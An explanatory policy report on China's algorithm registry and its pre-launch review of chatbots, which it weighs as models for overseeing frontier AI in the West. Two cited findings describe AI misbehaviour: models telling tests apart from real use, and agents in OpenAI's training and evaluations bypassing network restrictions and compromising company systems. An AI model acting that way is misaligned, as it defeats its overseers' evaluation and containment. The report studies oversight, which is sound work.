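# China's algorithm registry and pre-launch AI review as models for overseeing frontier AI

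## Registries, approvals and what each lets a government do

Companies must file details of recommendation algorithms and similar software in China's 2022 algorithm registry. Since 2023, many have also had to put their chatbots through a government review before public launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs both procedures. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's primary internet and cyber regulator. The CAC also led the seven government bodies that issued the 2023 rules on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video.

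Governments, legislators and researchers in the United States and Europe have also written laws, orders and proposals for the most capable AI models. Some would have developers report a model to the state, some include a request to test it, and a few would make its release depend on official permission. Many resemble the Chinese procedures on paper, but "registry" and "approval" are loose terms, so two schemes with the same name can give a government very different powers.

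### Frontier models and open-weight models

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that developers set by training the model on data and that determine how it responds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) use the term for highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous, so the duties they propose would apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They also concede that the definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

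The usual solution is a compute threshold, which covers any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set it at 10^26, and *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) noted that no model had yet reached that level. The main appeal of such a threshold is that developers can work out in advance whether a model will cross it. But compute is only a proxy for capability, because good data and new algorithms can also bring a model to the state of the art, as Anderljung and colleagues point out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers at Chinese institutions, instead defines frontier AI by capability. It sets no threshold and includes the agents and robots built on top of models.

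Most people use a frontier model through an app or a programming interface, so the developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, repair faults or cut a user off. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this lets researchers with little money study and adapt the model, and lets a hospital or law firm run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere, but it also lets malicious users retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The report adds that hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but nobody can retrieve the copies already on other people's machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore puts worst-case testing, including deliberate retraining for harm, before release.

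### Why a government might want to know, or to consent

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for state involvement. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. Models also spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, adds that developers collect most of the rewards of a successful model while whole populations bear the risk of a disaster, and that competition favors firms that skimp on testing.

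These reasons make a stronger case for governments knowing about models than for governments approving them. McKernon and colleagues want a registry because governments otherwise depend on what developers volunteer, but they oppose attaching a licence to it. They argue that safety tests for AI are immature and that a licence would enforce standards whose effects nobody understands well. *Certified Safe* favours approval because frontier models are few and expensive and developers know far more about them than officials do. However, it acknowledges that two problems remain unsolved: what requirements a safe model should meet, and which experiments would show that it meets them.

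The value of a pre-launch veto depends largely on whether officials can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A sceptic of licensing can fairly object that a veto would then rest on guesswork, but so would a developer's decision to release, which is permanent for an open-weight model. Anderljung and colleagues favour licences only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They also call for care that the burden does not entrench the leading companies.

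### From disclosure to recall

The weakest step is public disclosure, in which a developer publishes a document about its model and officials learn only what the public learns. Notification is stronger, since the developer must tell the state about the model but need not wait for an answer. A notification can also contain more than a public document because it can stay confidential. The notifications required by the 2023 American order covered security arrangements and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Officials still rely on the developer's own account.

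Access for government testers removes some of that dependence, since officials or their contractors run the model themselves. The current American example is an executive order of 2 June 2026, under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing or preclearance. Testers who find something alarming can warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to hold the model back.

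Under approval, or licensing, the developer may not release the model until the state consents. *Certified Safe* uses aircraft as its main example. A manufacturer brings a design to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the two work out tests that would show the aircraft is safe, and the manufacturer may sell it only after the agency has checked the results. A state can also require approval before training. Anderljung and colleagues see a case for this because thieves can steal a model, and its developer can use it internally, long before launch.

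Recall is the strongest of these powers in law because it lets a government withdraw products already in use. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died. In practice, the strength of recall depends on the product. A company can take only minutes to switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, whereas an order to recall an open-weight model would affect little beyond the original download page. A government's last chance to stop an open-weight model is therefore before release.

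A government also does not have to take these steps in order. According to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), American drug makers did not have to submit anything before selling a drug until 1938. The government knew very little about what was on sale, but it could force a product off the market if it proved the label false and misleading.

### Visibility and veto

Two separate things run through these steps. Visibility is what the state knows, and veto is what it can stop.

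A company register is a familiar example of visibility. Until March 2024, the registrar at Companies House, which keeps the British register, had to accept any filing that was "properly delivered", according to the UK government's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* factsheet, and had few means of querying one that looked false. Anyone could look up a company, but some of the information was false. The registrar then gained the power to query and reject filings, a modest veto over entries on the register but not over how companies do business. In the first year, according to Companies House's *Then and now* (2025), the office queried and removed false or misleading information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious applications.

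Drug approval is a familiar example of a veto. Under the American law of 1938, a manufacturer's application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The 1962 amendments reversed the default, so that a drug could go on sale only after the agency had approved it, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. The FDA could still block a drug under the older rule. In September 1960 it received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that later proved to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused the application for lack of evidence despite heavy pressure from the company. The veto prevented sales, but the agency did not know that the company was meanwhile distributing the unapproved drug to nearly 20,000 patients in the United States, and so did not stop it. The FDA identified 17 American cases of thalidomide-linked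 birth defects.

The written law may not settle which power a government has. Under de facto licensing, a procedure is voluntary or requires only notification on paper, but in practice officials hold back a release until they are satisfied. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, compares two scholars of Chinese AI policy on this point. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observations that many firms merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan, however, finds that regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

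Any scheme of outside testing can have a similar gap. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to check from the authority to stop, and observes that independent evaluators of frontier AI today have only the ability to check. It counts someone as in control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while stopping still makes a difference.

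### One procedure, two aims

Content security in Chinese regulation means keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of what a service shows or generates. Zou and Zhang identify the safety of information and content as the concern that China's AI regulations share. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control over AI systems. Chinese researchers also treat the two separately, with the World Internet Conference listing risks to the integrity of information in one category and catastrophic and existential risks in another.

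The same procedure could be used to censor a model or to check it for dangerous capabilities. In both cases a company fills in a form, gives officials a test account and waits while they question the model. Much of the process could stay the same if officials asked about pathogens instead of banned topics. Bit Wise similarly suggests that a Chinese licensing system would be a strong tool of social control now and potentially a formidable one for frontier risks later. A safety review could also be turned into a censorship review, which is a reason for caution about giving any government such a procedure, whatever its original purpose.

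China's pre-launch review is too narrow in scope to be a model for overseeing catastrophic risk. It is designed to control what reaches the public, so the 2023 rules exclude research and development, as well as business applications that do not serve the public directly. Catastrophic risk can arise before any launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. A review that begins when a company seeks to launch a public service would have come too late.

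### Six questions to ask of every case

1. What does the rule regulate: a service, a model, a developer or an export? A rule about public services does not reach a model that its developer uses only in-house.
2. What triggers the duty? It may be a compute threshold, a dangerous capability or, in both Chinese procedures, the public-opinion trigger, which catches services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities".
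3. When does the duty fall due: before training, before release or afterwards? With open weights, anything after release is too late to prevent harm.
4. What does the company hand over? A name and address let officials find someone to hold responsible. Test results and direct access to the model let them judge the product.
5. Who tests, and for what? A company may test its own model, or officials or outside contractors may do it, and a model that passes a test for forbidden speech may never have faced one for help with a cyberattack.
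6. Can the state refuse, and can the company appeal? The British registrar must give a reason for rejecting a filing, and the company can correct it and try again. Bit Wise heard from a Chinese lawyer that a chatbot cannot really fail its review, because the company just adjusts the model and resubmits. A company in that position may wait a long time without ever receiving a decision to contest.

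A government's power to stop an AI system deserves some suspicion if it exists only on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not count such a power as real until someone had used it or tested it under independent observation.

### Borrowing, resembling and avoiding

A Western scheme *borrows* from China's system if its drafters cite the Chinese procedure as a model, say that they drew on it, or reproduce features too specific to be a coincidence. A mention in a survey of foreign laws is not enough. *Certified Safe* borrows in the same sense from the FAA, since it openly takes its procedure from the agency's certification of aircraft.

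A scheme *resembles* China's if it serves the same purpose but has a separate origin. McKernon and colleagues note that New York City set up a registry of the algorithmic tools used by its own agencies under a 2019 mayoral order, well before China's registry opened. Governments have long kept registers of risky things, and two governments can develop similar ones independently.

A feature should be avoided if copying it would do harm, whether or not it comes from China. A power to hold back a product indefinitely, without written reasons, would let officials block a model on grounds unrelated to its dangers.

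## China's 2022 algorithm registry

The algorithm registry, the older of the two Chinese procedures, grew out of a dispute over a news app. Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), made by ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, used an algorithm to choose each reader's stories. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its readers values. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper, replied the same month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologized publicly. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) writes that the Party was alarmed because it had always been able to hold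 a person responsible for featuring a story, and now software made the choice.

Press coverage added a second concern, the treatment of delivery workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long exposé of Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98 percent of China's food-delivery market. Their algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The article caused a public outcry. Advisers who worked on the algorithm rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason the rules protect workers at all.

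The idea of a registry may have come from a Chinese law professor or from New York. In 2016 a student died after bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The legal academic Liu Deliang then called for a register of algorithms, so that regulators and the public could tell whether Baidu had altered its results for money. An expert the CAC later consulted on its rules pointed to New York City's existing registry. Sheehan treats this only as a possible inspiration, but it suggests that Western governments adopting a registry would not simply be copying China. The CAC also had domestic models. Chinese authorities have long kept registers of things like construction projects and published books, and the CAC had opened one for blockchain services in 2019.

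### The March 2022 rules

The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* took effect on 1 March 2022 (English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). They cover five types of algorithm, which generate or synthesize content, personalize recommendations, rank and select items, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions. Platforms must promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and lists of popular searches. They must also let users switch off recommendations, and protect pay and rest time for workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns.

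Only services that meet the public-opinion trigger have to file. The 2022 rules do not define the trigger, so lawyers turn to CAC rules of 2018, which list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming and similar services. Those rules also cover any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can mobilize people for a particular activity. Wang and Yang, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a law firm's guide for companies, advise reading this broadly, since almost any service that provides information to the public might count. The trigger depends on a service's influence over people, not on how capable its underlying technology is.

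Article 24 requires a provider to file within 10 working days after it starts the service. Article 25 then gives officials 30 working days to respond, so a service can run for about eight weeks before the CAC must respond. Officials have little discretion over the filing. They must grant it, issue a number and publish the entry if the papers are complete, and must refuse it and explain why if anything is missing.

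Article 27 separately requires providers that meet the trigger to conduct a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations". It sets no passing standard and does not require providers to wait for the result before launching. Under Article 28, officials can also conduct their own assessments and set a deadline for fixing any problems they find.

On paper, the registry is a notification system, although Chinese lawyers disagree about that. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (Liu, 2025) reviews four readings of the filing: a licence, an official confirmation, a notification, or a purely administrative act that changes nobody's rights. Liu prefers the last, partly because officials check only the form of what companies submit, but also wants stricter review before launch, which would bring the procedure much closer to a licence.

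### What a company enters, and who sees it

The CAC published its first 30 filings in August 2022. Most were a single page of short answers, and Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found almost no meaningful detail in them. The social media platform Weibo, for example, said it ranked popular searches by the sum of their search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du write that an outsider could essentially have guessed this.

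The registry's website also offered companies a user manual with screenshots of the form, which showed that the state collects far more than it publishes. Two Chinese documents describe parts of the form that the screenshots leave out: the *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, and the *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau. A company first files its own details, and can file an algorithm only after officials have accepted them.

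| Part of the filing | What the company enters | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name | Public and state |
| Company | Person responsible for algorithm security, signed commitment, account of internal security arrangements | State only |
| Basic information | Algorithm's name, type and field of application | Public and state |
| Basic information | Algorithm security self-assessment, uploaded as a PDF | State only |
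| Text for publication | Basic principle, operating mechanism, setting and purpose | Public and state |
| Detailed attributes | Name and source of every open-source and self-built training dataset; whether inputs include biometric or other personal information | State only |
| Detailed attributes | Sections on the model, the algorithm's strategy, and its risks and safeguards | State only |
| Linked products | Apps, websites and functions that use the algorithm | Public and state |

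The self-assessment is probably the most revealing document, but outsiders cannot read it. Sheehan thinks companies are likely to follow the CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments, and CAICT describes concerns about information content as a core starting point for such assessments. However, the Chinese word for "security" also means "safety", and Sheehan and Du think the report might also cover the misuse of generative models or adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The report could also be cursory.

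The form does not appear to give officials the code. Sheehan and Du found no sign in the manual that filing gives the government access to the algorithms themselves, and other reporting supported their conclusion. Some observers had assumed that filing would give such access.

Public entries have become somewhat more informative since 2022. Youku's *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, a page where the video site publishes details of its filings, includes an entry for an assistant that helps viewers find films.

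- **Name and type:** "Youku generative synthesis algorithm", in the generative or synthetic category.
- **Basic principle:** A model trained on users' searches and a database of programmes turns a casual request into a structured query. Youku's ordinary search engine runs the query, and a second model turns the results into a conversational reply.
- **Operating mechanism:** Youku made both models by fine-tuning a large language model, meaning that it trained an existing model further for this task. One filter screens the user's words for sensitive, pornographic or violent material, and another checks the reply.
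- **Setting and purpose:** Vague film searches and chat about films, to work out what the user really wants.

Youku describes roughly how the assistant works and where the filters are, but does not name the underlying language model, give its size or report how often the filters fail.

### Deep synthesis and the companies behind the service

The registry soon widened to synthetic media. Chinese regulators had worried about deepfakes since 2019, when a television drama clip in which a user had swapped one actress's face for another's went viral. In 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed the more neutral term "deep synthesis" for all AI-generated media. The CAC adopted the term, perhaps because of Tencent's lobbying, and defined it broadly enough to include text, so the deep-synthesis rules already covered chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials had signed the rules five days earlier,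 in November 2022, and the rules took effect in January 2023.

These rules also extended the registry to technical supporters, which supply technology for another company's synthetic-media tool. Both technical supporters and service providers, which offer such tools to users, must file, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024). A supporter can describe how it delivers the technology instead of linking its algorithm to a product. The registry can therefore include a company whose model the public uses only through another firm's app, which can help a regulator trace a fault to its source.

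In practice, providers of synthetic media apps often cannot wait until after launch to file. Wang and Yang report that the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers will not list such an app until it has a filing number. Article 24 still places the filing duty after launch, but these private companies have made filing a condition of reaching most users.

### What the lists reveal about the industry

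Wang and Yang counted 1,919 deep-synthesis algorithms and 448 others on the public lists in August 2024. Liu reports 940 deep-synthesis entries for April, so that number had roughly doubled in four months, and today's total is presumably much higher. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 1,245 services, but for the separate large-model filing.

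The first list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月） (2022)*, shows that the registry covered a wide range of services from the start. Of its 30 algorithms, 17 were for personalized recommendations, and the services ranged from Weibo to a parenting advice app. According to Tencent's entry for its news app, the app ranks top stories using an "intervention strategy". Baidu filed the software it uses to find and remove illegal content, so the list includes some censorship tools.

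Later filings let researchers see where the generative AI industry was based and what it was making. Of the first 100 generative algorithms, CAICT found that 87 percent came from Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai, and that 54 percent generated text. Service providers made 64 of these filings and technical supporters made 36. By August 2024, the ratio of service providers to technical supporters among all deep-synthesis filings was about three to one.

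However, the totals are a poor measure of how many AI models China has. Youku lists five algorithms for one video platform, while a single ByteDance filing covers Toutiao and two video apps. Companies also file for reasons largely unrelated to the public-opinion trigger. The app stores demand filings, and one district of Guangzhou offers up to 200,000 yuan (around $30,000) for a completed one.

Readers also cannot check what companies claim in their entries. After the *Renwu* exposé, Meituan said in its public filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan did not establish whether this helped the riders, and noted anecdotal evidence that their work remained grueling and precarious.

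### Does a filing describe a model?

A government has model-level visibility if it can tell which models exist and what each can do. The registry provides this only in part, because companies register algorithms rather than models. CAICT explains that the filing number belongs to an algorithm, which the company then links to products. For Baidu's chatbot, the algorithm is more or less the model. The company filed the "Wenxin [Ernie] Large Model Algorithm" and linked it to the chatbot's app and website. Youku's entry for its film assistant covers two models, both built on a third that the public text does not identify.

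The form also reveals little about how capable a model is. The fields that Sheehan and Du could see do not cover training compute, or tests of whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Companies might disclose some of this in the sections that the manual does not show, but a regulator interested in catastrophic risk would want to ask for it specifically. The known parts of the form are much better suited to establishing where data came from and who is responsible.

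Even a full description would be hard to use without expertise. Sheehan and Du cite a press report that ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting. Even developers often cannot explain why a deep learning model produces a particular output. Liu complains that the required information is superficial and that companies largely decide for themselves what to publish. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a study of filings for generative AI, also finds that the authorities do too little to carry out their own duties.

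Sheehan and Du still see some value in an incomplete registry, because a basic outline of the country's influential algorithms helps officials decide what to ask for next. Before the registry existed, officials did not know what information they were missing. That value proved real in 2023, when regulators began to treat generative AI filings more like licence applications. Officials had learned fairly little from the registry about how these systems worked, but it gave them an established channel for demanding more.

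On 9 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) replaced the original registry website with a single system that combines filings for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The notice did not amend the 2022 rules.

### The six questions

1. **What does it regulate?** Algorithms in online services within mainland China and, since 2023, the technology that other companies supply for synthetic media. Purely internal systems fall outside it.
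2. **What triggers the duty?** Potential influence on public opinion or collective action, with no compute threshold or test of dangerous capability.
3. **When does it fall due?** Within 10 working days after the service starts, which is too late for an open-weight model.
4. **What does the company hand over?** Its identity, a description of the algorithm, its training datasets and a self-assessment. The known parts of the form do not ask for code or weights.
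5. **Who tests, and for what?** The company assesses itself, mainly for content security as far as outsiders can tell. Officials may run their own assessment, but they need not do so before accepting a filing.
6. **Can the state refuse, and can the company appeal?** Officials may refuse an incomplete filing and cancel one that rests on false information. If a company will not correct a failure to file, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan (around $15,000). The 2022 rules provide no appeal procedure.

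## China's review of chatbots before public launch

Article 17 of China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires providers whose services meet the public-opinion trigger to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and file their algorithms in the existing registry. Bit Wise found essentially the same duties in the 2022 algorithm rules. In practice, though, a company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public must first let officials question the chatbot, and may have to retune it several times before they accept it.

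### How a repeated clause became a stricter procedure

Article 6 of the CAC's first draft, published in April 2023, explicitly required providers to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 of the final version covers only services that meet the trigger. The Library of Congress also describes this article as a duty to apply for an assessment, but the Chinese text requires the provider to carry one out and sets no deadline for it. Article 17 requires the filing to follow the 2022 rules, which set a deadline after launch.

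The final version also lightened other duties, according to Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The draft required providers to ensure that whatever their AI generated was true and accurate, and gave them three months to retrain a model so that it stopped producing illegal content. The final version asks for appropriate measures and drops the deadline, which would have been expensive to meet. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft came out, quietly lobbied for softer rules, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper on the cycles in Chinese AI policy. Zhang also points to rivalry inside the government. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but the planning, science and industry ministries that co-signed the final version wanted the AI industry to grow.

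In practice, however, regulators began to hold back their acceptance of filings, at first through informal exchanges with each company, according to Sheehan's study for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Bit Wise reports that in the summer of 2023 the authorities resorted to a 2018 assessment for "new technology or new applications", which also involved the police, and that some lawyers called the result "security assessment 2.0". The large-model filing, run by the CAC alone, later replaced this arrangement.

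The CAC never formally announced the second system, which it calls the filing of generative AI services. One of the few public signs of it was that completed filings appeared in notices from provincial offices and on a separate CAC list, instead of on the algorithm registry's website. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had come first and that formal law might follow.

Chinese lawyers now speak of "dual registration" or "dual filing". The second filing applies only to the generative part of a product. If an app combines a chatbot with search and ranking algorithms, those algorithms need only the ordinary algorithm filing, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *China Trends and Developments*.

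### From first filing to launch

A company usually begins with the ordinary algorithm filing, which lawyers described to Bit Wise as relatively easy and largely a formality. Baidu made two of these filings for Ernie, one as a service provider for the public app and website, and one as a technical supporter for the products it sells to other businesses. Many products need no further filing, but a public chatbot or image generator generally must then complete the large-model filing.

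Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether the company applies to start that second stage or waits for the CAC to ask. By 2026, companies seem to start it themselves. Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, tells them to consult the CAC office in their home province and to prepare both filings in parallel where appropriate. Sabio writes for AppInChina, which sells help with these procedures and so has an interest in making them sound difficult, but the guide is one of the more detailed recent descriptions.

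The company then sends in its documents, which include five attachments:

- a security self-assessment report, with the company's account of its own tests
- a model service agreement, which sets the terms of use
- the rules for annotating data, meaning the instructions for people who label training material
- a list of keywords that the service blocks
- a set of test questions for evaluating the model.

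A technical standard covers the last three, including the pass marks. Besides these attachments, the full file Sabio describes covers the model's architecture and version, how the company trained and fine-tuned it, its computing resources, and any other company's technology it depends on. Providers must also explain the sources, languages and scale of their training data, and keep the licences and contracts that show they may use it. Officials therefore learn far more about a model from this procedure than from the known parts of the 2022 form. Sabio does not mention any duty to report capabilities such as finding software vulnerabilities.

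The company then gives the provincial CAC test accounts for the unreleased product, so officials no longer depend on the company's description of how the model behaves. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organizations, but did not say which. The CAC does not publish what the testers ask, but all the insiders Bit Wise consulted expected content security to be the main concern. According to Sabio, a common cause of delay is a safeguard that the documents describe but the testers find missing or ineffective.

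If officials dislike the model's answers, the company fine-tunes it and the officials test it again, which can take several rounds. It is less clear who makes the decision. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that the offices only forward the papers to Beijing. Practice may differ between provinces. Sabio's more recent account describes a provincial review followed by a national one, and the central CAC records the completed filing.

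Provincial offices announce new filings on their WeChat accounts, and the central CAC gathers them into a national list. Companies must show the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page.

Contact between regulators and companies continues after launch, much as it does between the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and ordinary online platforms. Sabio's list of continuing duties includes updating the filters, reporting serious incidents and reassessing the model after a material update. Officials may not follow those updates closely. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing, although more than 1,100 services had already completed the procedure. Companies revise their models often, so either most revisions do not count as changes to a filing or companies are not reporting them. Failing to track updates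 would be a serious gap in overseeing catastrophic risk, since a later version can have abilities that the reviewed one lacked.

Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the Measures took effect. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, gives this date while arguing that published requirements let prepared companies launch faster. Ernie Bot is weak evidence for this because invited users had been trying it since March, which gave Baidu more than five months to adjust it before the launch. It also went public before the written tests existed, since the first draft of the technical standard came out in October. Baidu must therefore have satisfied officials through the informal exchanges that Sheehan describes, and the CAC has not published how many rounds these took.

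### A lighter registration for products built on filed models

Many companies that offer an AI feature send users' requests to another company's model through a programming interface. If that model has already completed the large-model filing, the company offering the feature only needs to register its app with the local CAC office, which gives it a launch number to display.

Whether a company can use the lighter route or needs the full filing depends mainly on whether it has altered the model. Sabio (2026) explains in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that a company can usually write its own prompts and design its own interface and still use the lighter route. Attaching a library of documents for the model to consult may also be acceptable, but the local office should confirm this. A company that fine-tunes the model, merges it with another or runs a downloaded open-weight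 model itself for the public will probably need the full filing.

The registered products are ordinary. In May and June 2026 they included customer service for the ride-hailing company Didi, a dictionary from NetEase, the assistant for Beijing's citizen hotline and an app from a traditional medicine hospital in Gansu.

Registration is still a review, since the local office may ask for test results and a test account, and may require changes before it issues a number. Sabio advises companies to allow several weeks to several months. The review is lighter because officials do not examine the underlying model's training data and development again. This is sensible when most of the risk comes from the model itself, but less so when the app adds something important, such as the ability to act as an agent. Sabio warns that such an addition may invalidate the original assessment.

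The lighter route also favours Chinese models. An app that calls an overseas model with no Chinese filing generally cannot use this route, and a full filing would need extensive cooperation from the model's foreign developer. Sabio advises many foreign companies to set up a Chinese entity and build on a model that has already passed review.

### The number of filings, and the missing failures

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed the official large-model filing in 2025, more than in all previous years combined.

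| Date | Services that completed the large-model filing | Applications that completed the lighter registration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given | Bit Wise |
| April 2025 | 346 | not given | Hogue-Spears |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

New filings rose from 48 in January and February 2026 to 133 in September and October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Registrations, which involve a lighter process, rose from 46 to 224 over the same months, so most new entrants now register instead of filing.

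A few provincial offices handle much of the work. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) claims more than 200 filed models for the capital, about 30 percent of the national total at the time. Guangdong had 266 filed models by 24 November 2026, according to Yicai's *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Documents and testing differ between provinces, so the habits of a few offices probably determine how a large share of the industry is reviewed.

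These figures do not show a pass rate, because the CAC lists only successful applications. It does not say how many companies applied, gave up or are still waiting. A company can always retune its model and resubmit, so outsiders cannot tell an unsuccessful application from one that is still under way or was never made.

In May 2024, the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models, of which about 45 percent had completed the filing. Officials had not necessarily blocked the other 55 percent. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

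Waiting times are equally hard to establish. The CAC does not guarantee a processing time or publish an average. Sabio, a practitioner, estimates that a full filing can take several months, particularly if the model needs repeated tests or repairs. A company that has to keep retuning its model could wait much longer. The rising totals do not show how long reviews take, because they could reflect more applicants, more staff or an easier review.

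### Registration or licence?

Zhang and Sheehan disagree about whether this procedure amounts to licensing. Zhang reads the written rule as requiring a licence, and calls China the first and only country to require one for launching such services. Drawing on lawyers' observations, however, Zhang describes the practice as mere registration. Sheehan reads the written rule as requiring registration but sees the practice as closer to licensing.

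Zhang's argument for leniency is mainly about incentives. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American restrictions on chip exports and a weak economy in 2023 gave it further reasons to help them. These incentives make it plausible that officials would avoid crushing the industry, but they are weak evidence of how officials handle a particular company's filing. Zhang's article also cites lawyers who found the assessment more time-consuming and notably more stringent than earlier ones for online services.

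Bit Wise tried to settle the question using official documents, Chinese legal commentary, and interviews with several lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. Its conclusion is closer to Sheehan's view: regulators clearly get access to generative AI products before launch and can keep them offline if dissatisfied. Two parallel procedures may explain part of the disagreement. A lawyer who calls the process a mere registration could be thinking of the ordinary algorithm filing, which is the only procedure required for many products.

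The lawyers' direct experience is valuable evidence because the written rules give so little detail. But Bit Wise does not name the lawyers, say how many there were, or identify any product that the CAC held back. The interviews took place between April and June 2024, when the procedure was still changing, and the lawyers contradicted one another on basic points. Sheehan also commented on a draft of the study, so it is not a fully independent check on Sheehan's view.

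Later accounts from practitioners support the central finding. Sabio describes live tests and repairs before a company receives its filing number. Yin and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, warn that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed. If officials decide when a filing is complete and can remove a service that lacks one, they have a veto, even though the procedure is called a filing. De facto licensing is therefore a fair description of the large-model filing, though not of the ordinary algorithm filing.

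There is much less evidence about how often officials use that veto, or how long it lasts. More than 60 services a month completed the filing in the autumn of 2026, so the requirement is not a general barrier to the market. It probably changes many products and delays some, but the number that never launch is unknown.

### What the review costs companies

Delay is the most direct burden on companies, and it is worse because they cannot predict it. Sabio advises foreign companies to plan for the review while designing the product. A company that waits until the end may find that its model, hosting or contracts cannot meet the requirements, and will then have to rebuild part of the product.

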